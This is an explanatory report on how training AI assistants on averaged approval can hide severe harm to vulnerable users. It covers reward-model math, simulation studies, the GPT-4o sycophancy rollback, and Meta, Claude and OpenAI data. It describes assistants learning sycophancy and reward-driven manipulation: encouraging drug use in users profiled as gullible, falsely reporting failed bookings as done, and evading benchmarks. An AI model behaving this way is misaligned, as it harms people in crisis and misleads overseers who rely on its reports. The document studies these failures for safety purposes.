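# Average wellbeing gains and severe harms to vulnerable users in trained AI assistants

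## How an average can hide severe harm to a few users

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly by collecting judgments of their responses from paid raters and users, then adjusting the assistants to raise their average scores. An average over millions of conversations can rise while a few people are seriously harmed, such as someone in a suicidal crisis, someone whose delusion the assistant confirms, or someone who has stopped talking to anyone else. How often this happens and what developers should change in response are open questions in AI safety. The answers depend on what goes into the average, and so on how training works.

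### How an assistant is trained

Developers start from a base model, a language model trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It continues text and does not yet answer people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completed the sentence with the right name, then continued with loosely related scraps of web text.

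Developers next show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a team of about 40 contractors and, at this stage, about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time. From these rankings the developers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments and gives each response a number, the reward. Training adjusts the reward model $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring response $A$ to response $B$, given prompt $x$, comes out as

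$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A larger gap in reward between two responses means that raters prefer the higher-scoring one more consistently. The reward scale doesn't match any one rater's, because raters disagree, and Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's pooled comparisons.

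The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for an imperfect score produces responses that score well but serve people badly. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one response. The score therefore doesn't account for what happens to the user afterward.

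Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and developers often train them on mathematics and code using rewards that a computer can check. Human preferences still matter most for tone, warmth and other qualities that are hard to specify. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company weighs against each other, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The last is an approval signal, meaning any record of whether a user liked a response, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating or continued use. OpenAI had added one to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy, or telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI uses averages again after training, when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users and compares aggregate thumbs and usage figures before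 deciding whether to release it.

### Three different averages

Leaving the penalty aside, reinforcement learning raises an average taken at three levels: over users, over each user's conversations, and over the responses the assistant might give, since it draws its responses at random and can answer the same prompt in different ways. Let there be $N$ users, let user $i$ have $n_i$ conversations, and let $x_{ij}$ be the text of the $j$-th of them up to the point where the assistant $\pi$ responds with $y$. Then the objective is

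$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{ij})}\big[r(x_{ij}, y)\big].$$

This average counts every user equally, but real data are seldom weighted this way. A pool of conversations gives more weight to people who talk to the assistant often, and a pool of ratings gives more weight to people who rate it often. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) writes such averages as a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \bar{r}_i$ of each user's mean score, in which only the weights change. Equal weights of $1/N$ give the per-user average, weights proportional to $n_i$, the user's number of conversations, give the average over conversations, and weights proportional to the number of ratings a user leaves give the average over ratings.

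Whether a change looks like an improvement can depend on whether scores are averaged over users, conversations or ratings. For example, if 90 light users with 10 conversations each all score a change at −1, and 10 heavy users with 100 conversations each all score it at +1, the average over users is −0.8. The average over conversations is about +0.05, because heavy users account for 1,000 of the 1,900 conversations. If light users rate one conversation in ten and heavy users rate one in two, the average over ratings is about +0.69.

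*Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains that when a trial assigns a treatment to whole clusters of patients, such as hospitals, the difference in means depends on whether it is averaged over patients or over clusters if the treatment's effect varies with cluster size. Similarly, if each user is treated as a cluster of conversations, the average over conversations differs from the average over users whenever a change affects heavy users differently from light ones.

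Pooled and per-user averages can differ in ordinary product data. In *How to Measure Your App*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared the two versions of 8,338 performance metrics from 152 experiments at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. About 10% came out differently, because the pooled version overweighted heavy users, who also tended to own better phones. In only 13 of these did the two versions show opposite effects; in the rest, only one version showed a significant effect. The metrics measured things like how fast the app opens, so the results don't show how much the two averages would differ for wellbeing.

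In 2022, Ouyang's team partly limited heavy users' influence by taking no more than 200 prompts from any one user ID. But none of the three averages protects vulnerable users by itself. If 0.2% of users are in danger, and they talk to the assistant and rate it as much as everyone else, they get 0.2% of the weight in all three.

### Vulnerable users and tail harms

A user is vulnerable if, at the time of the conversation, a bad response is much more likely than usual to seriously harm them. A tail harm is a harm that is rare across all users but severe for the person it affects. Most conversations with vulnerable users end without a tail harm, and tail harms can also happen to people who seemed to be at no special risk.

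The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, uses a similar definition. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) applies the term to anyone whose circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm". It treats vulnerability as a spectrum on which any customer can move, for a short period such as a hospital stay or a long one such as lasting unemployment. Triggers include bereavement, job loss and the end of a relationship. In February 2020, 46% of UK adults had at least one of the guidance's risk characteristics, and by October, after the pandemic began, 53% did. The definition used here is much narrower, but people move in and out of it in the same way.

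A user's vulnerability can be lasting, as with chronic illness, poor literacy or years of isolation, or temporary, as with a suicidal crisis, a manic episode or the weeks after a death in the family. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude and graded the user's vulnerability in each, from a stable state with good support to acute crisis. Grading each conversation suits temporary vulnerability, because a label fixed to an account would soon be out of date.

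Tests with simulated users suggest that harm depends a good deal on the user's temporary state. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps with the same personas at two stages of a crisis, ideation and planning. The share of conversations with five or more harmful instances ranged from 30% to 100% at ideation, depending on persona and app, and from 70% to 100% at planning. Each percentage comes from only ten conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found the most concerning chatbot behavior with simulated users in psychosis or mania, less with depression or insecure attachment, and the least with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores for concerning behavior were significantly lower with simulated users who had none of these conditions, so the harm was concentrated among those who did.

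An evaluation based on a typical user will miss severe harm to a few vulnerable ones. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had three leading assistants answer questions on health and money, then scored each answer for safety twice, once for a generic user and once for a user with a detailed profile. The generic score was about 5 out of 7 ("safe"). The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable profiles, which combined several risks such as debt, illness and isolation. The judge was a language model that the team did not validate against human experts at scale, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Much like the generic judge, a reward model scores a prompt and a response without access to circumstances the user never mentioned.

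### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering a change to an assistant with a million users. On a scale that accurately measures how well users' lives go, the change raises the scores of 99.8% of them by 1 point each and lowers the scores of the other 0.2% by 200 points each.

| What the developer measures | 998,000 helped users | 2,000 harmed users | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
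| True change in wellbeing | +998,000 | −400,000 | +0.598 |
| Each user can record only +1 or −1 | +998,000 | −2,000 | +0.996 |
| The same, but harmed users also approve | +998,000 | +2,000 | +1.0 |

The change looks beneficial in every row, and it looks more beneficial as the measurement gets worse. Three separate faults contribute to this, and fixing one can leave the other two in place.

One possible fault of an average is that it lets gains to some users offset harms to others. If a change gives 499 of every 500 users one point of wellbeing and takes 200 points from the other, the average gain is 0.598 points. Training would adopt this change even if the reward perfectly measured how well users' lives go and not merely whether they approved. It would do so for any loss below 499 points per harmed user. Whether this is a fault is a moral question that better measurement can't settle. Someone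 who cares about total benefit can accept the trade, but someone who compares people one by one will object that dropping the change would deprive each of the other users of only one point.

A scale too short to record severity is a problem even for people who are content to judge by averages. If the loss rises to 600 points per harmed user, the true average falls to −0.202, but the recorded average stays at 0.996 because −1 is the lowest possible score. Research tests can have the same limit. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses only two labels, harmful and not harmful, and lists the lack of severity grades among its limitations. Pairwise comparison has this weakness too. Its main drawback, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that it may hide how strongly a person prefers one response.

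Gölz and colleagues calculated how much the loss of intensity can reduce users' average utility. In their model, each user's utility runs from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people pick the response that is better for them. At β = 5, a person picks the better response about 92% of the time when half the scale is at stake and about 99% of the time when all of it is, so doubling the stakes barely changes the data. They prove that if each user gives a single comparison, any training method can, in the worst case, fall short of the best achievable average by a factor of at least roughly β/2. At β = 5, that leaves about two-fifths of the achievable average. Asking each user for more comparisons does not remove this limit for the standard method. This worst-case result does not estimate the loss in any deployed assistant, but it shows that training on comparison data can fail to serve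 users well even on average.

The remaining fault is a signal with the wrong sign, as in the bottom row of the table, where harmed users approve of the response that harms them. A longer scale doesn't help if they would rate that response ten out of ten. Suppose the developer finds a safer response that spares the 2,000 users any loss, but those users dislike it. The true average rises from 0.598 to 0.998 while the recorded one drops from 1.0 to 0.996, so training pushes the assistant back toward the harmful response. There is evidence that this could happen. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced the effect in simulation with only 2% of users vulnerable. A wrong sign also undermines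 remedies for the other faults. For example, a developer who trains for the least satisfied users, and measures satisfaction by approval, will overlook users who are being harmed but are pleased with the assistant.

Developers can respond in five main ways. They can keep raising the overall benefit and handle crises with separate safeguards. They can give each user equal weight, rather than each rating. They can keep crisis, sensitive and children's conversations out of training. They can train to improve results for the worst-off group, whether or not anyone has labeled its members. Or they can train to improve the worst conversations, regardless of which users have them. Supporters of these responses disagree on four factual questions: how much the average user gains, how common severe harms are, whether an assistant can recognize a vulnerable user in time, and how much protecting that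 user makes the assistant worse for everyone else.

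## How approval from users in crisis can teach an assistant to harm them

For most requests, a user's approval is a reasonable guide to whether a response helped. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works, and OpenAI says that a thumbs down on ChatGPT usually means something went wrong. Ratings from users in crisis or holding delusions can be misleading, because these users may like a response for the same quality that makes it harmful.

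### Why harmful responses can earn approval

The simplest reason is that validation feels good. If someone suspects their colleagues of spying on them and their family keeps saying they are imagining it, they may feel great relief when an assistant agrees. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified, the assistant most often risked distorting a user's beliefs by validating what the user already suspected, and it rarely made up false information. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated.

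People rate a response within minutes, but the harm from a relapse or an angry confrontation may take days or weeks to appear. By then, few are likely to go back and change the rating.

A false belief can also hide the harm from the person giving the rating. Sharma's team found conversations in which users had acted on beliefs that Claude confirmed, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, yet most still held the belief. This is harder to fix than the timing problem. Asking users again after a month would reveal many decisions they had come to regret, but users who still held the false belief would still approve of the response that confirmed it.

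Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if an assistant can win their approval by harmful means. Training is most dangerous for users who are both gameable and vulnerable, but some users are only one of these. Someone in a suicidal crisis who gives a thumbs down to a response that encourages suicide is vulnerable but not gameable, and their rating trains the assistant to avoid such responses. Someone who thanks the assistant for a flight booking that failed is gameable, because they can't see the error, but they may be at no special risk.

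### Why a small share of users is enough

Training can teach an assistant to give a harmful response to the 1% of users who reward it, even if the other 99% punish it, as long as the assistant can tell the two groups apart. If it has to treat everyone alike, it learns to avoid the response.

The standard training goal in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. With $\lambda$ as the weight of that penalty, training maximizes

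$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's mix of responses has moved from the starting model's. Suppose that every conversation shows one of two contexts: $v$, which only vulnerable users produce, and $o$, which everyone else produces. If a share $p$ of conversations are of type $v$, the objective splits into

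$$J(\pi) = p\,J_v(\pi) + (1-p)\,J_o(\pi).$$

The first term depends only on how the assistant responds in context $v$, and the second only on how it responds in context $o$. An assistant that can respond differently in the two contexts can therefore maximize each term separately. Multiplying $J_v$ by 0.5 or by 0.002 changes its height but doesn't move its peak. At that peak, the odds of a harmful response $h$ against a safe response $s$ are

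$$\frac{\pi^*(h\mid v)}{\pi^*(s\mid v)} = \frac{\pi_0(h\mid v)}{\pi_0(s\mid v)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(v,h)-r(v,s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The share $p$ of vulnerable users has dropped out. Suppose the starting model gives them the harmful response once in 1,000 times, the reward for that response is 1 point higher than for the safe one, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The exponential is then about 22,000, and the fully trained assistant gives the harmful response about 96% of the time. If the reward for the harmful response is instead 1 point lower, the assistant gives it about once in 22 million times. Both results hold whether vulnerable users are half of all users or one in 500.

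The penalty doesn't help much either, because it is averaged over users together with the reward. As vulnerable users become rarer, their approval adds less to the average reward, but changing how the assistant treats them also adds proportionally less to the average penalty.

Rarity slows the learning. The training gradient in context $v$ is multiplied by $p$, so in simple gradient training a group of 2% has 25 times less effect than a group of 50%. Training also can't reinforce the harmful response until the assistant produces it. In a million training conversations, 0.2% of them with vulnerable users, an assistant that gives those users the harmful response once in 1,000 conversations would give it about twice. A developer who stops early may therefore never see the behavior. But that protection weakens as developers train for longer, add more data or collect fresh ratings after each release.

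The result changes if the assistant can't tell users apart. Say that gameable users score the harmful response $a$ points above the safe one, and everyone else scores it $b$ points below. When both groups produce the same context, the reward is an average over them, and training favors the harmful response only if

$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b.$$

If both groups feel equally strongly, the gameable users would have to be a majority. If they were 2% of users, they would have to feel more than 49 times as strongly as the rest.

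In real conversations, users usually give imperfect hints about whether they are gameable. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and 60% of them mention that they have stopped seeing their friends, compared with 1% of other users. Then about 55% of the users who mention this are gameable. If both groups feel equally strongly, training favors the harmful response for everyone who mentions it, including the 45% who would have preferred the safe one. The share of gameable users still matters when hints are imperfect, but a strong enough hint can outweigh a small share.

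*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports experiments comparing training in which users' traits are visible with training in which their goals are hidden. It describes hidden goals as the default when developers train for empathy. When traits were visible, training produced targeting much like that found by Williams and colleagues. When goals are hidden, theory predicts that training optimizes for an average over user types, but doesn't predict what the resulting behavior looks like.

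The clean split between contexts is an idealization, because an assistant uses the same weights in every conversation and what it learns in one context affects others. Ordinary users' ratings could teach a general habit of honesty that limits the harmful behavior, or the behavior could spread to people who never rewarded it. Only experiments can show how differently a real model treats the two groups.

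### Targeting in simulation

Williams and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety, on approval from simulated users. They used an iterated version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes responses labeled good more likely and responses labeled bad less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because each response is labeled on its own, without a competing response to the same prompt.

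In each round, the assistant held conversations that started from a new set of situations. A language model playing the user rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the assistant on both with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated assistant.

The experiments used four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings that fail because of a software error, advice about risky choices, and political questions. When harmful behavior could win approval from every simulated user, it appeared within a few rounds of training. The assistant encouraged drug use and theft in the therapy setting, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

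The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Each user had a short profile, like one an assistant with a memory feature might store. Gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' profiles implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to respond appropriately to almost everyone else.

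In one test of a model trained with 10% gameable users, the researchers gave the same man two different profiles. He had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted, and asked whether a small dose would get him through the week at work. The assistant told him to take it when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but challenged the idea that he needed the drug when the profile described him as willing to look at how addiction affected his family.

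The assistant could also learn whom to target from an arbitrary cue. In follow-up experiments with half the users gameable, the researchers replaced gullibility with a favorite color, and the assistant learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it learned to target gullible people, possibly because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more cautious. When the researchers removed the profiles and left only subtle differences in what users wrote, the assistant struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but could do so after two.

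They also gave both groups identical opening messages, so the assistant could find out who was gameable only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users, as the averaging argument implies.

#### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. This may be because examples about other topics and other users add separate terms to the split objective without changing the reward for a harmful response to a gameable user.

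Filtering worked better and often reduced harmful behavior, but the results were uneven. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead started talking users out of making them, a tactic the judge often missed. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

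Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. Adding safety data improved models' scores on these benchmarks but didn't make the models safer in the therapy setting. A benchmark of general questions contains few of the cues that set off the harmful behavior, so a good score is weak evidence that the behavior is absent.

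#### Limits of the demonstration

The most important limit of the experiment is that the researchers instructed the simulated gameable users to approve of harmful responses. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is trained on such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a small minority of such users is enough to cause harm, since a model can learn to identify them during training.

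Other parts of the setup may have made targeting easier than it would be in practice. The profiles spelled out the relevant traits, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Selecting conversations with extreme ratings may also have magnified the influence of a small group. If all the gameable users' conversations had ranked at the top, 2% of conversations would have supplied about a third of the positive examples. But the small model explored only by random sampling, and stronger training methods might find harmful strategies that it missed. Harmful behavior also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

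### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed assistant is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, the small trials that OpenAI runs before a release. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process didn't yet include a specific test for sycophancy that could back them up. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favorable results and launched the model.

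The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In its detailed account, OpenAI says that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable responses, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with harms that users notice later, but it would do less for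 a user who goes on believing what the assistant told them.

This is strong evidence that favorable averages can accompany a harmful change, since OpenAI relied on those averages. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the signal's effect from that of the other changes it made at the same time.

The episode also doesn't show targeting, because GPT-4o became more sycophantic in general. That is partly why OpenAI noticed within days. If the model had changed only toward people in crisis, most users and testers would have seen nothing unusual, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would barely have moved. OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. To catch a targeted change, its tests would also have to imitate the users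 the model had learned to treat differently.

### Approval signals at Meta

Two reports from Meta give more technical detail about training on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. Users gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of messages. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, then trained the chatbot on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love.

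In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Isolated or dependent users seem most likely to turn up in these kinds of conversation, though the team didn't measure vulnerability or harm.

Predicted Love conflicted with safety. Users rarely love a refusal, so the reward model gave lower scores to refusals even when they were appropriate. The team tried filtering unsafe examples out of its training data, saw only a marginal improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. But the safety reward scored only responses to deliberately harmful requests, while the Love reward scored only responses to ordinary users' conversations. A distressed user's message looks more like an ordinary conversation,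 so protecting that user would depend largely on how well training on harmful requests generalized.

Training for approval can make an assistant behave in odd, unintended ways as well as sycophantic ones. The most heavily optimized version of the chatbot said "bye" in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user said their day was going badly, the response that scored higher on Love still offered to talk about it, but ended with reassurance and a list of resources, while the baseline ended with "What's on your mind?" The higher-scoring response isn't clearly worse for the user, and it might fit some safety guidelines better.

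Meta's later work relied on approval less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, but judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Among other problems, users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and this reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had reported.

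The team still used these signals to help rank alternative responses and pick the best as examples for the next model to imitate. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which response was more engaging. So even a developer that had seen the danger let approval influence what its assistant learned, though it optimized for approval less strongly.

Users can also deliberately exploit an assistant's dependence on their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's responses. A few ratings can therefore matter even when the assistant doesn't single out the users who gave them.

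### What Claude's ratings show

Sharma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether real users approve of potentially harmful conversations. Separately from their main sample, they analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model graded each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. An action counts as distorted when it goes against the user's own values, for example when someone sends a breakup message written by Claude that doesn't express what they feel.

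For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. The researchers say the pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't seem to be only because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

They then looked at conversations in which the distortion seemed to have actually happened:

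| Type of distortion | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

People who had sent a message they regretted often gave a thumbs down, whereas those who had adopted a false belief tended to approve. This fits the idea that a false belief keeps people from noticing the harm.

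But part of the difference comes from how the researchers identified these cases, which was by looking for signs within the conversation. Signs of distorted actions often included regret, such as a user saying that the message they sent "wasn't me," while signs of distorted beliefs included acceptance, such as a user thanking Claude for opening their eyes. Users who express regret will usually rate a conversation lower than those who express gratitude. The method would miss someone who acted against their values and never returned to say so, and that person may well have left a thumbs up.

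The ratings have other limits. Users who choose to rate may differ from those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the distorting part. Most importantly, the incentive in training depends on how the same users would have rated a safer response, which nobody knows. For example, users might approve of conversations about their relationships because they enjoy long, attentive replies, and might have approved just as much of a reply that questioned their assumptions.

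Users who rate potentially harmful conversations often rate them favorably, so it's plausible that some users in crisis reward harm. But the data also don't isolate vulnerable users, so they can't show whether users in crisis reward harm more than others do, or whether Claude learned to treat them differently.

#### A test of a standard preference model

Developers don't usually train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma's team also tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invited a distorting response, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim or to decide for them, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. For each, they sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had another model label which ones supported the distortion.

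They then picked the response that the preference model scored highest, first among a few responses and eventually among all 32. Choosing from a larger set imitates stronger training pressure. As the set grew, the share of distorting responses would rise if the preference model tended to score them higher than other responses, and fall if it scored them lower. The share changed little.

So the preference model didn't show the clear tilt found in the thumbs data. One likely reason is that an assistant usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its responses. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then learn only tricks that work on raters in general, and can't target a gullible one. Paid raters also judge other people's conversations, so they don't feel the relief of hearing their own suspicions confirmed.

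The result isn't very reassuring, though. A model trained partly for harmlessness should have reduced the share of distorting responses, and this one didn't. The average over 360 prompts was flat, but the share could have risen on some prompts, including the few that resemble a delusion or a crisis, and fallen on others. Choosing the best of 32 responses also applies only mild pressure compared with full reinforcement learning, which can make a response common even if it starts out much rarer than one in 32. And the labels were noisy. The labeling model sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference, or to identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "you know best."

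### What is unknown about current training

Approval is only one of several signals in current training. Sharma and colleagues note that developers also often add artificial examples generated from written principles. Whether the danger is serious in a given assistant depends on how these signals combine when a vulnerable user is present. Suppose a harmful response gains $\Delta_A$ in predicted approval over a safe one and loses $\Delta_S$ on a safety reward, and the developer gives the two signals weights $w_A$ and $w_S$. Training favors the harmful response if

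$$w_A\,\Delta_A > w_S\,\Delta_S.$$

Outsiders can't check this inequality for the leading assistants. OpenAI, for example, names several of its reward signals but doesn't publish their weights. The size of $\Delta_S$ matters as much as the weights. A safety reward that reliably catches instructions for self-harm may give almost the same score to a response that gently confirms a delusion and one that gently questions it. Even a heavy weight on safety would then have little effect, and a small weight on approval could determine which response training favors.

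A developer could measure both gaps directly by taking conversations that show signs of crisis or delusion, writing a safe and a harmful reply to each, and comparing the scores from every reward model it uses in training. Anthropic's test is the closest published example, but it covered a single preference model, used invented conversations, and reported only an average over prompts, most of which didn't involve a crisis.

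## The case for raising overall benefit and handling crises with separate safeguards

The simplest response to these dangers is to leave the training objective unchanged. The developer keeps raising the assistant's average benefit and handles crises through specific rules, expert-written examples, and product features such as helpline links. OpenAI and Anthropic already work partly this way, so the approach can be judged on its record.

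### Why keep the average

Supporters believe that most people gain from using assistants, and that a new objective would put those gains at risk to solve a problem that affects few users. They also argue that an average does reflect severe harm. In the worked example, 2,000 users in a million each lost 200 points, which lowered the average by 0.4 points. A developer that measured those losses correctly would raise the average by adding any safeguard that prevented more loss than it caused.

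A safeguard can also protect vulnerable users with little harm to others, because it acts on only a few conversations. Suppose it prevents the loss for half of the 2,000 users, which raises the average across all users by 0.2 points. It also triggers by mistake for 1% of everyone else and makes the assistant one point worse for each of them, which lowers the average by about 0.01. The net gain is 0.19 points. Now suppose that a new training objective prevents all of the harm but makes the assistant a quarter of a point worse for everyone else. The net gain is only 0.15 points, so the safeguard is better on average even though it misses half the people in danger. These figures are invented, and a new objective that did less harm to everyone else could reverse the result.

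A mathematical argument also supports this view. An assistant that can recognize a crisis can learn a separate response to it, however rare crises are, so the developer doesn't have to give vulnerable users extra weight as long as the safe response earns the higher reward in their conversations. Users' own ratings may not favor the safe response, but clinicians' judgments might. Crisis conversations are rare in ordinary data, but experts can write as many as training needs.

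No developer has a score that weighs every harm correctly, though. Separate safeguards correct the score where the developer knows it is wrong, so their value depends on how many of its errors the developer has found.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how. The company began by writing detailed guides to good and bad responses in three areas:

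- **Psychosis and mania**, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion.
- **Suicide and self-harm**, including indirect signs of risk.
- **Emotional reliance**, meaning an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that crowds out the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Ordinary enjoyment of the chatbot doesn't count.

Depression got no guide of its own, because OpenAI considered that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

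More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, and others rated responses from different models. OpenAI then trained the model toward the behavior the guides describe.

In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model's response takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a breathing and grounding exercise and suggests talking to a doctor or a trusted friend. A user looking for validation might rate this kind of response poorly, which is why supporters want experts to define the target.

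OpenAI also made changes outside the model, widening access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take a break during long sessions. A router, software that chooses which model answers, had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. For people using GPT-5 Auto and non-reasoning models, OpenAI began sending these conversations to the newly updated default, GPT-5 Instant, so that users would get help faster. Some users complained about being moved between models.

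Other safeguards involve people. When OpenAI detects a user planning to hurt someone else, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. In 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of concern for privacy. In May 2026, it began letting adults name one trusted person whom it may alert if its automated systems and trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm.

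### How much the update helped

OpenAI measured the results in three ways, each with different conversations and judges. In one, clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model. The other two compared it with the August 15 version of GPT-5.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses, judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in live traffic | Compliance on deliberately hard tests, scored automatically |
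|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | About 80% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so the August model's 73% failure rate in the last column doesn't mean that it failed 73% of real users with signs of psychosis.

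Testing on conversations where the old model failed can also inflate the improvement. A new model that failed just as often overall, but in different conversations, would still beat the old model on that test. That may be one reason non-compliance fell by 89% on the hard psychosis test, while clinicians saw only 39% fewer undesired responses.

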